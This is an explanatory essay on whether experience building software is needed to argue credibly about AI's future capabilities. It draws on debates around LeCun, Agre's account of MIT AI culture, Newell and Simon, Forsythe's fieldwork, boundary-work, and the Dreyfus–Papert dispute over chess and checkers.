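# Whether One Must Be Able to Build Software to Argue Credibly About AI's Future Capabilities

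## What the claim says and what it could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Engineers, philosophers, economists and others argue about whether anyone can build AGI, how soon, and what would happen next. They also argue about who is competent to join the debate. Some engineers and researchers hold that a person must be able to build software systems to argue credibly about AI's future capabilities, a claim this report calls the building requirement. Its strict form admits only practising engineers with programming and mathematical experience. Opponents hold that reasoning about intelligence is legitimate, and can be correct, regardless of who does it or what they have built.

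In *What are the prerequisites for grasping the truth*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about who can judge the risks of AI, one commenter wrote that the ability to program is "probably not sufficient, but it is definitely necessary". The commenter's reason was that programming trains people to notice their own confusion, because programs based on confused thinking visibly fail, not that it teaches them how AI works. Another participant called this a "high priesthood" claim.

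Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), has relied on a different version of the claim. According to the writer jai, in a video script on the Effective Altruism Forum, LeCun called it a "simple fact" that those terrified of AGI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". The roboticist Rodney Brooks had remarked in 2017 that those who warn about AI do not work in it, as Axios reported in *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. jai answered LeCun with a list of worried builders: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with LeCun, and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In doing so, jai disputed LeCun's claim about who is worried, but not the requirement that one must build AI to be credible. The number of worried builders matters a great deal if only builders'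 fears count, but much less if an argument can be good whoever makes it.

LeCun and Brooks were answering people who expect a lot from AI. AI researchers had earlier raised a similar complaint against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who expected little from it.

Fisher and Severini (2025) give one of the fuller statements of the opposing view in *Making AI Inevitable*. The two Georgetown University political scientists compared people who expect AI to transform society with people who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technical progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. They think science could not prove an answer to any of these questions, and they want philosophers of history, science and technology, along with political theorists, to count as experts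 on them. They concede that some disputes, such as whether current methods will keep improving as they are scaled up, are highly technical, and that the public has reason to defer on those. They therefore disagree with LeCun largely about how much of the AGI debate is technical in this way.

### What counts as AGI, and who counts as a builder

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, and that by others today's systems still lack essential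 faculties.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, and judges that current systems clearly fall short. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it psychologically, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, weights them equally, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories.

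Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim against several such definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under a definition based only on task performance, but failed under the psychological definition and under one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones could not settle it under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing workers.

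Experience building software can settle only part of the debate about AI's capabilities. In 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argued that by reasonable standards some artificial systems are now generally intelligent, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they had redefined the term and mistaken performance on tasks for intelligence. An engineer can tell both sides what a model does and how it came to do it, but having trained the model does not settle their disagreement about whether that amounts to general intelligence.

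A builder is someone whose work is writing, training or engineering AI or other software systems. That covers a lot of people with little in common, and "able to build" could mean any of these:

- The person can program at all. This bar has been dropping for decades. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng, who recalls that programming became easier in the 1960s when keyboards replaced punchcards. Someone who now describes a program in English and gets working code back has a program, and perhaps none of the mental discipline the LessWrong commenter had in mind.
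- The person has built large software. Such a person knows how systems of many parts fail, and may never have touched machine learning.
- The person has trained machine-learning models, and so has watched a system acquire abilities that nobody wrote into it line by line.
- The person works on the most advanced models. On this reading most professors of computer science are outsiders.

The LessWrong commenter's claim requires only the ability to program. LeCun's remark is about people who build AI models, which excludes most programmers. Evidence for one version does little to support the other. If debugging cures muddled thinking, a web developer benefits as much as an AI researcher. If familiarity with large models is what matters, the web developer has no advantage over a historian. The ability to program also doesn't bring much insight into intelligence by itself. *Above-Average AI Scientists*,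 an essay on who is fit to work on AGI, retells a story about the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who at twelve set out to write a program that would pass for human in conversation. He finished the user interface and the code that splits a sentence into words, but got stuck on the routine that had to understand the question.

The strict form of the claim also requires mathematical competence. This is separate from the ability to build software, so someone who insists on both needs a reason for each. Proving that some kind of network cannot compute some function takes mathematics but no code, and many good programmers never use calculus at work.

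### Needed for what?

The phrase "credible argument" conflates the soundness of an argument with the credibility of the speaker. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. A speaker's credibility is how much reason a listener has to believe them without having checked the argument. Suppose a retired teacher and an engineer at an AI company both argue that a model cannot know who won an election held in 2026 because it learned only from text written before 2025 and nobody has given it anything newer. Their arguments are equally sound, but a listener who knows nothing about the model has better reason to take the engineer's word for what text it learned from. If the company publishes that information, the listener can look it up, and the engineer no longer has an advantage on this argument.

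With the two apart, "prerequisite" turns out to have at least three meanings.

The claim could mean that people need building experience to be right about AI's future capabilities. Taken literally, this is false, because a single sound argument from a non-builder refutes it. A more careful version is that non-builders are right only by luck, because they cannot tell which premises about AI are true.

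The claim could mean that, by default, only people with experience building software are worth listening to. This rule for deciding whom to listen to can be useful despite exceptions, just as a spam filter is useful even if it blocks an occasional good email. Its value depends on how often the people it excludes are wrong, and how much a listener loses by ignoring them when they are right.

The claim could also mean that people need experience building software before others should believe them without checking. On this more modest reading, somebody who has never trained a model should not expect others to accept their account of training on trust, but they can still lay out their argument for others to examine.

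Speakers can easily switch between these meanings. Someone might claim that outsiders cannot be right about AGI, then respond to a counterexample by saying only that outsiders should not expect to be taken at their word, which hardly anyone had denied.

### Four kinds of claim about the future

How much building experience helps also depends on what the argument is about.

An in-principle claim is about what some class of machines can or cannot ever do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make such a claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the complex system that underlies human thought. Rapaport (2023) replied that they had shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques. He argued that they had not ruled out other kinds of theories and that an intelligent machine might not need a perfect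 model. A builder could refute Landgrebe and Smith by building an AGI, but no number of failed attempts would prove them right, because the next attempt might use a different method.

Claims about the limits of a given method are where a builder's knowledge looks most useful. In 2024 LeCun said that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT, would never lead to true AGI. His reasons, as TechSpot reported them, were that they lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. The planning part has since become hard to maintain without qualification. AGI Society describes a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan its actions with no instructions in words. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that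 kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. An engineer would know to ask about that adapter. A philosopher who saw only the lower score could easily mistake a fact about the surrounding software for a limit of the method. Still, LeCun is a builder of the first rank, and his experience did not spare him the trouble. (He might reply that a model with such equipment is no longer the bare language model he meant, which is a dispute about where a method ends.)

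A forecast is a claim that a named capability will arrive by a date, or with a stated probability. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance of this by 2027. The same experts put the date for even odds of full automation of labour at 2116. A gap of 69 years between two such similar-sounding milestones suggests that the wording of the question affected the answers. People who train models may know that a particular obstacle was overcome last month, and that should help them forecast the next year. Over twenty years, the outcome also depends on investment, chip supply, law and the habits of employers.

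Claims about consequences concern what AI would do to the world once it existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make such a claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work in AI and see the book as an attack on their work, respond in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They first object that the book offers too little evidence, and this objection would be just as strong if Yudkowsky and Soares had trained a hundred models. Experience building AI does help with one part of such an argument, which is how trained systems behave when something goes wrong. Other parts concern what companies and governments will do, and an economist or a historian may know more about those.

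People who build AI disagree about its consequences. LeCun told TIME that a slightly flawed superintelligent system taking over at once is "not the way it will work", while according to jai, Hinton agrees that advanced AI "could figure out how to kill humans". Fisher and Severini report that Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, more engineering experience would not resolve the disagreement.

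### The argument as three premises

Defenders of the requirement seldom set out their reasoning in full. A fair reconstruction, on the reading that concerns who deserves a hearing by default, goes like this:

1. Building software or AI systems gives people knowledge that bears on what AI will be able to do.
2. People cannot get that knowledge any other way.
3. Without that knowledge, people's arguments about AI's future go wrong too often to deserve a hearing.

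The conclusion, that arguments from people who have never built such systems do not deserve a hearing, needs all three premises. The first alone shows that builders have something to contribute, but gives no reason to exclude anyone else. If the second is false, a non-builder who picked up the knowledge from reading, from another discipline or from years of talking to engineers would qualify. If the third is false, non-builders do lack something, but this weakens their arguments too little to justify ignoring them.

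"Building" also has to mean the same thing throughout. A defender who supports the first premise by citing what people learn from training the largest models cannot then count everyone who has written a script as a builder.

The premises need separate tests because they call for different evidence. The first depends on what builders know about the systems they make, and the second on how people learn. The third depends on track records. Excluding non-builders improves the debate only if builders are wrong less often, and defenders of the premise tend to leave out that comparison.

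## How a working program became AI's test of an idea

The expectation that people who argue about AI should be able to build software is older than the present argument about AGI. Much of it comes from the way early AI laboratories judged research. Philip Agre, who worked in the AI Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and received his doctorate in computer science there in 1988, gave one of the fullest accounts of this. In 1997, after he had left the field and become a social scientist, he described how AI had taught him to think and why he had found it so hard to criticise.

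In the AI field Agre describes, a research project produced a working system, preferably one whose methods looked new and likely to be useful elsewhere. An "idea" was a way of building systems, or a way of looking at a problem that suggested a promising design. People told the field's history mainly as a sequence of programs, and only secondarily as a series of debates. Some researchers wanted explicit mathematics and others were content with an impressive demonstration, but they agreed that a theory of planning, for example, had to produce a program that solved planning problems.

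Early AI research was a small field centred on MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Military agencies paid for much of the work and supervised it lightly. Researchers shared results through internal reports, one big conference and an early computer network, and many graduate students never learned to write for journals. In those conditions a running program probably counted for more than a well-argued essay simply because colleagues could see it run.

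Agre treats the attitude as understandable. Early AI programs gave far more detailed mechanical accounts of reasoning than philosophers had managed a short time before, and the people who had stayed up at night getting them to work expected decades more of the same progress. Programming also provided a check that they found missing in other subjects, since vague wording can't make a method work on a case where it fails. Agre often heard colleagues call philosophy a failed project and the social sciences sterile, on the grounds that neither had AI's exact methods.

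AI researchers' standard answer to critics of how they formalised reasoning was that the critics were free to formalise it differently, and that everyone would listen once they had a working system of their own. Agre also encountered an explicit rule against criticising other people's work, under which the only proper argument was that one's own system did better on some problem.

### Programs as experiments

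The best case for this norm comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the lecture they gave on receiving the Turing Award in 1975 and published the next year. Both were at Carnegie Mellon and had been writing AI programs for twenty years. They argued that every new program is an experiment, and that its builders learn the result by watching what the program does. The builders can also trace its behaviour to its structure, so they can learn a lot from one experiment. If they hoped a theorem-proving program would escape combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth in the number of possibilities to search, and it didn't, a few runs and a look at the code would show them why. They wouldn't need to build a hundred copies and compile statistics.

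The lecture describes how running programs corrected a view that had seemed sound on paper. Some researchers who came to theorem proving from mathematics and logic resisted heuristics (rules of thumb that steer a search) because they could not prove that a search using them would find every proof that exists. That is a respectable standard in mathematics, but meeting it does not limit how long a search will take. Their programs kept generating search trees too large to explore, and the researchers eventually turned to heuristics.

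Newell and Simon also complained about theories that nobody had turned into programs. They said behaviourist and Gestalt psychologists had not shown that their proposed mechanisms were enough to produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that their theories were so loose that one could easily reinterpret them as theories of information processing. This is close to the everyday argument that prose hides gaps. A programmer has to supply the step that an author can skip by writing "the mind then recognises the relevant facts". The young Scott Aaronson's conversation program stalled at such a step.

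The case for the norm is strong, but the lecture also contains several reminders of its limits. Newell and Simon credited two of the deepest insights in their field to work from the 1930s, before there were modern computers. Alan Turing and other logicians had worked out that no machine can compute some things, and that a single universal machine can do whatever any other machine can. The lecturers also described a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners missing. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the 62 squares that remain? A program could try arrangements for a very long time. The missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so anyone who notices this can tell, without running a program, that no arrangement will work.

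Experiments can mislead, too. Newell and Simon thought it an important empirical finding that brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess, though they knew of no theory that ruled it out. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, relying heavily on a search of about 200 million positions a second. The earlier programs had tested brute force fairly on the machines of their day, but the result did not hold on much faster ones.

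This norm also falls short of requiring critics of AI to be programmers. Newell and Simon wanted evidence from running programs, but their argument doesn't depend on who writes the programs or who draws the conclusions. A historian who had never written code could cite the theorem provers that failed because their search trees grew too large. Critics would need to be programmers only if programmers alone could read the results correctly, and the lecture offers no argument for that.

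### Agre's three objections

Agre agreed that building things is an important way of learning about the world. But he thought it was wrong to require people to build a working system before they could be heard, and he gave three reasons.

One objection to requiring every paper to end with a new system is that any field needs room to reflect on its own methods and concepts. Criticizing other people's work helps researchers judge work better, and it lets in ethical questions and methods from other disciplines. Agre argued that even someone who cares only about better systems should want this, because the requirement keeps many useful criticisms from ever appearing. A defender of the norm could answer that without some such filter, the field would publish too much bad commentary. That is a real problem, and Agre did not try to measure it. But it is an argument for having some filter, and editors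 in other fields reject bad criticism without requiring critics to build anything.

Agre next objected that AI mixed science with engineering. People can criticise a scientific theory for faulty reasoning, for not fitting the evidence, or because another theory fits just as well. They criticise an engineering method by showing that it isn't useful. AI researchers made scientific-sounding claims about knowledge, learning and language. When a critic said they had misdescribed these things, most replied that this was beside the point, since their systems displayed knowledge as such and not human knowledge in particular. Then they went back to comparing their systems with people. Agre attributed this to a clash between two vocabularies, not to dishonesty.

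The main exception he named was Newell and Simon's own group, which fits the lecture. Newell and Simon had proposed that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They called this an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Researchers wrote programs to test whether such systems are sufficient. To test whether they are necessary, researchers studied people solving problems aloud and checked whether a program could account for what they did. So the two men who best defended programs as experiments also accepted that their claims about minds had to be tested against evidence about minds. Their defence therefore doesn't cover researchers who dismissed that kind of criticism.

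Agre's remaining objection is that the demand forces critics to state their dissent in the language they are disputing. His main example was the word "planning". In a 1960 book from which a generation of AI researchers learned how to talk about plans, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram defined a plan as more or less any hierarchical process that controls the order of an organism's actions. In AI programs, a plan was much narrower: a stored structure that the machine executed like a computer program. Researchers slid between the two meanings without noticing. A critic who denied that people get through the day by executing stored plans therefore seemed to deny that human behaviour has any order at all. If the critic then wrote a program that worked on other principles, somebody would point out that it could also be described as having plans, and conclude that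 it was nothing new.

AI researchers could easily restate behaviourist and Gestalt theories in AI's terms. Newell and Simon took this as a sign that the theories were vague, while Agre took the same ease of restatement as a sign that AI's terms were vague. Either could be right in a given case, and we can find out by asking whether calling something a "plan" rules anything out. Writing another program won't answer that question, because it is about what the word means.

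The demand for a rival system also fits some critics much better than others. It's reasonable to ask someone who claims to have a better design to produce it. But someone who argues that a method will never reach a certain goal has no program to show, and a doctor can see that a treatment has failed without having a cure. The demand fits even worse on the other side of the AGI debate, where it would require people who think AGI would be dangerous to build it.

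### RA and Pengi

Agre met the demand anyway. For a couple of years he filled a notebook with episodes from his daily life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. He came to believe that most ordinary activity is improvised in familiar surroundings, and that AI was badly wrong to picture people as making plans and then carrying them out. He looked for help from outside critics of the field, including the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Hubert Dreyfus, whom Seymour Papert of Agre's own laboratory had attacked in a scathing memo. They led him to the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose books he at first found impenetrable because he was trying to read them as specifications for a machine. His colleagues had the same trouble understanding him. They told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to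 write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's.

His first program, RA, worked in a "blocks world", a simulated table of toy blocks that AI researchers often used for experiments. RA repeatedly reasoned through its situation from scratch, as fast as it could, whereas a conventional program would have drawn up a plan and executed it. The second program, Pengi, was mostly the work of Agre's fellow student David Chapman. It played a video game by steering a penguin around the screen, improvising as RA did but with a more realistic model of vision.

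Both programs ran, and Agre did not regard either as a failure. But after a few years he saw that they had repeated some of the confusions he had wanted to escape. Both viewed their worlds from above, as if the agent were infinitely far away except for the cartoon hand or penguin it used to move things. In RA's world the blocks had their names written on them, so the program's symbol for each block was already linked to the right one. Pengi was not automatically given a complete picture of its world, but it had no body and so no real location, which meant that anything on the screen might matter at any moment. It could keep track of a particular object only by following it across the screen, much as RA depended on names. Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for.

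The claim that a few runs will reveal a program's flaw holds when the flaw makes the program fail. Pengi could play its game reasonably well, and its makers found the conceptual problem only after years of distance and a lot of reading in philosophy. But Agre would have had a much harder time showing anyone the bird's-eye assumption if he hadn't been able to point to it in two working programs, one of them partly his own.

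Building Pengi also got Agre's ideas heard. Other researchers cited the 1987 paper on the program widely, and work in that style became an accepted approach within AI. Agre suspected that military interest helped, because the US military had just begun to look at autonomous battlefield robots, which also have to cope with unpredictable surroundings. Suchman's criticism of the same planning model reached the field without a program. She worked at a Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, where she learned enough of her colleagues' concepts to argue with them about their work but never acquired their technical skills.

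Later readers disagree about what Agre's experience shows. Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, argues that the project reached a limit that no better program would have removed. On this view, human existence as Heidegger described it is open-ended, and programming it turns it into a mechanism and loses that open-endedness. Agre's lasting contribution was then to push technical researchers towards examining their own assumptions. If that's right, some ideas about intelligence can't be written as programs, and a field that considers only programs will miss them even when they are true. Such an idea could well have consequences for programs, for instance that programs of a certain kind will keep failing at a certain kind of task, and other people could test that with their own programs. This would answer a sceptical engineer who might object that an idea with no consequences for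 any program is of no use to AI.

In *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, Blackwell (2025) reads Agre as a fellow practitioner might, having spent twelve years as a software developer before joining Cambridge University's computer science department. Blackwell thinks the deepest divide in work on AI is between people who make things and people who criticise them, and doubts that many can do both. Blackwell also credits Agre with observing that philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they were building it. That would put Agre close to the view that one must be able to build software to argue credibly about AI, but I don't think his 1997 account supports the observation as Blackwell states it.

 

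He did hold that technical research advances only through a designer's own practice, and that nothing replaces the daily work of getting things to run. But he also called the philosophical critique that came with RA and Pengi a contribution in its own right. On his account, people need to build to reform AI from within, which is a much weaker claim than saying they need to build to be right about its faults.

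### What the builders of expert systems left out

A program tests an idea only against the situations that somebody thought to try. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe saw how much this can miss when she did fieldwork among builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's student essay on her research, describes how a "knowledge engineer" sat down with an expert and slowly turned the expert's reasoning into formal rules. Most projects used a single expert and relied on interviews, without watching the expert at work.

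In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reported that the builders used the word "work" very selectively, even when describing their own days. They left out social activities and maintenance, according to *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). Forsythe argued that the builders carried the same habit into their study of the experts, and so gave their systems an incomplete version of what the experts knew. Part of what they missed was tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. The systems then failed in real situations. The builders called this "falling off the knowledge cliff" and saw it as a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought their unexamined assumptions were also to blame.

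Her evidence has limits. Roy objects that she studied a narrow group, and that other AI researchers of the time knew that any formal representation of knowledge omits things. Fieldwork like hers also can't show how much of the failure came from the builders' idea of work and how much from the crude rules they had to write in. Still, Roy notes that users resisted many expert systems that performed very well on technical measures, which suggests that the builders' tests left out something that mattered to users.

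Kawakami and colleagues argue that the problem persists in modern AI. They reviewed its use in social work, home healthcare and school teaching, three occupations they knew from their own research. In one case, developers misunderstood how social workers screen reports of child maltreatment, and evaluators then judged the tool by measures that didn't match what the social workers were trying to decide. Three occupations are too few to show how common this is. Newell and Simon could fairly answer that a failure in a social work office is an experimental result like any other, but interpreting this result took people who understood the office's work.

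### Whose interests the norm serves

The demand for a working program could be explained as a way of keeping outsiders out. Sociologists call this boundary-work, a term from Gieryn (1983), *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Scientists do boundary-work when they publicly credit science with selected qualities in order to mark some other activity as non-science. It helps them win authority and money, shut out rivals and keep outsiders from controlling their research.

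Gieryn's main example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science as practical and based on observation when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when arguing against engineers. Practical men, he said, knew what worked without knowing why. In one dispute, over how to light Britain's lighthouses, Tyndall advised the government and wanted more basic research, but officials preferred the advice of the engineers who had built the lighthouses.

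Boundary-work explains a good deal of what Agre saw. Researchers could present AI as a science of the mind when they wanted to speak about knowledge and language, and as engineering when a philosopher objected. Like Agre, Gieryn rejects the idea that this is simply bad faith. Science is both theoretical and practical, and Tyndall stressed whichever side helped him at the time. AI's critics do boundary-work too. Political scientists who want political theorists to count as experts on AGI are drawing a boundary that includes their own profession.

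Studying boundary-work doesn't show whether a boundary is in the right place. In Gieryn's other historical case, anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, invited the public to look at heads and judge for themselves, while his opponents insisted that only trained people could assess claims about the brain. The anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect, but they were also right about phrenology. One of the people who produced evidence against Combe was a philosopher, William Hamilton, whose measurements contradicted Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women. Hamilton's profession didn't make those measurements any less sound.

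## How AI researchers answered three early critics

By the time Agre's colleagues told him to answer them with a better program, AI researchers had been dealing with critics for about twenty years. Three of the best known were Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who did not program; James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician who had never worked in AI; and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built one of the most famous AI programs of the 1960s. If researchers rejected criticism mainly because the critic had built nothing, we would expect them to have treated Weizenbaum much better than the other two.

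### Dreyfus's case against AI

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT and wrote his first attack on AI for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had also published much of Newell and Simon's work. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began by comparing the field's promises with its results. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Eight years later, the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and still had no program that translated well. Dreyfus saw quick success on easy cases followed by unexpected trouble on harder ones. He compared researchers who called this progress to a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is getting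 closer to the moon.

Dreyfus explained this by arguing that people handle information in ways a digital computer can't. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, before working through possible moves. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results, but can also take account of an allergy to goldenrod if it matters. People also understand a sentence while leaving some of its words a little vague. Dreyfus argued that a computer needs every piece of information to be explicit and unambiguous. It would never finish listing the facts that might affect a race, and if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

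He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas. Computers could manage rote association, such as learning nonsense syllables, and simple formal tasks, in which he included checkers. They could do little with complex formal tasks such as chess and Go, and nothing with everyday activities such as using language. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that real progress beyond it would need a different kind of machine, perhaps one more like the brain.

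The paper therefore makes four claims that need different evidence: AI was stalling in 1965, the cause was the method of giving computers explicit rules and facts, digital computers have an inherent limit, and researchers were about to reach it.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, replied in an internal memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus "classifies as impossible programs a beginner could write", and gave examples.

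Dreyfus had argued that a computer would go round in circles trying to interpret a sentence, because each word's meaning depends on the context and the context consists of the other words. Papert answered that by the same reasoning nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since x depends on y and y depends on x, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1. Dreyfus saw a similar circle in defining "danger" in chess, because whether one piece is in danger can depend on whether others are. But programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, a program can compute the factorial of 5 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) as 5 times the factorial of 4, then compute the factorial of 4 the same way, and so on. It doesn't loop forever because it stops at 0, whose factorial is defined as 1.

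Dreyfus also thought computers would take too long to search very large lists. He seemed to picture a machine reading every entry. But if a million names are in alphabetical order, a program can find one in about 20 steps by looking at the middle name, discarding the half that can't contain the one it wants, and repeating.

Papert used the name "unthinkable fallacy" for the underlying mistake of deciding that no procedure exists because one can't think of one. Programming experience surely helps people avoid it, because programmers have seen many procedures that an outsider wouldn't guess. But readers can check Papert's corrections for themselves. The one about the equations requires only some school algebra, and his answer to the racing example requires no technical knowledge. A machine that ignores some factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will any other intelligent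 person, and Dreyfus had implicitly compared the machine with a human who never misses anything.

One correction did depend on a fact that an outsider could hardly have guessed, though he could have asked about it. In a later paper, Dreyfus noted that a robot took minutes to pick up a block, and he considered this a bad sign for robots that had to act quickly. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change, and that slightly different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second.

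Some of Papert's corrections prove less than his tone suggests. The two equations show that circular dependence alone doesn't stop a computer, but not that interpreting English is easy, and he admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

Papert attacked Dreyfus's competence as well as his arguments. He wrote that Dreyfus lacked the mathematical skill to say anything specific about how chess and checkers differ. He also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and after it won easily, he headed a section of the memo "Nor Can Dreyfus". How well a philosopher plays chess has no bearing on his philosophy, and Papert admitted that he was scoring a debating point. But the game did bear on Dreyfus's claim that the field had stalled, because he had cited the weakness of chess programs as evidence, and Greenblatt's program was much better only a couple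 of years later.

Papert wanted critics to know the subject, a weaker demand than asking them to build something. He complained that Dreyfus relied on an anthology of early papers and ignored nearly everything since 1960, including the work of several researchers who lived within ten miles of him. He found it hard to imagine philosophers clarifying AI's concepts without understanding its technical problems, but would not say it was impossible.

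Papert even supplied a good argument against the building requirement. The first aviation researchers built whole aeroplanes and flew them. By 1968, he observed, people who could not have built an aeroplane were solving the problems of supersonic airliners, and a metallurgist or a mathematician might make a fundamental contribution. He made the comparison to defend AI researchers who worked on narrow problems from Dreyfus, who habitually asked how intelligent their programs were. But if someone who can't build an aeroplane can discover what aeroplanes will be able to do, someone who can't build AI software could do the same for AI. The comparison gives less support to a critic with no relevant expertise, since the metallurgist's knowledge of metal is relevant to aeroplanes.

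### Chess and checkers

Papert chose checkers and chess for his most detailed criticism partly because they are relatively clear, but mainly because Dreyfus had given them more space than any other example. Dreyfus had put the two games on opposite sides of his boundary because, he argued, a program can search checkers deeply enough to play well, while in chess the number of possibilities grows too fast.

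Papert took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 in a checkers position. A program that considers every legal move and looks n moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, must then examine 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers.

| Moves ahead (n) | Checkers (7ⁿ) | Chess (30ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729,000,000 |
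| 10 | about 282 million | about 590 trillion |
| 20 | about 80 quadrillion | about 3.5 × 10²⁹ |

At six moves, chess has about 729 million possible sequences, about 6,200 times as many as checkers. Checkers reaches 729 million at about 10.5 moves. Any given amount of computing lets a program look about 1.75 times as far ahead in checkers as in chess. The number of sequences grows exponentially in both games, though faster in chess, and the arithmetic shows no point at which chess becomes a different kind of problem from checkers.

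The arithmetic also rules out a claim in Dreyfus's paper, that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". At a million sequences a second, a full search to that depth would take about 2,500 years for a single move. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant that programs occasionally follow a forced line of play that far. But chess programs can do that too, so on this reading the two games don't differ in this respect.

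Dreyfus can be partly defended, because he conceded that for a finite game like chess the obstacle was only practical. He wrote that the difference in degree "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind", which could have been true if computers had stayed at their 1965 speed. But if computers doubled in speed every two years, they would make up a factor of 6,200, a little under 13 doublings, in about 25 years. The important question turned out to be what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, and Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked it.

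Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, could examine 729 million positions in under four seconds. Chinook, a checkers program built by a group at the University of Alberta, had won the world title only three years earlier, in 1994. In 2007 the same group proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Nobody has solved chess in this way. Dreyfus had called checkers "completely calculable", and in a sense it now is, but computers beat everyone at chess without calculating it completely.

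### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's chess prediction, which came true thirty years late. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed Dreyfus's 1965 paper as one of five case studies. They classed him as an intelligent outsider with no AI expertise, and his paper impressed them. He had noticed a cycle of early success, big claims and disappointment, and expected it to continue. He had also identified ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition as serious difficulties for AI, so they judged him right for the right reasons. They thought his main fault was pushing his conclusions too far, especially in suggesting that computers were close to their limit.

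They may be too generous in crediting him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, since Greenblatt's program was playing respectable tournament chess within about two years. But they have a strong case on the larger pattern. Researchers had expected to extend their rule-based programs from toy problems to ordinary life, and mostly they couldn't.

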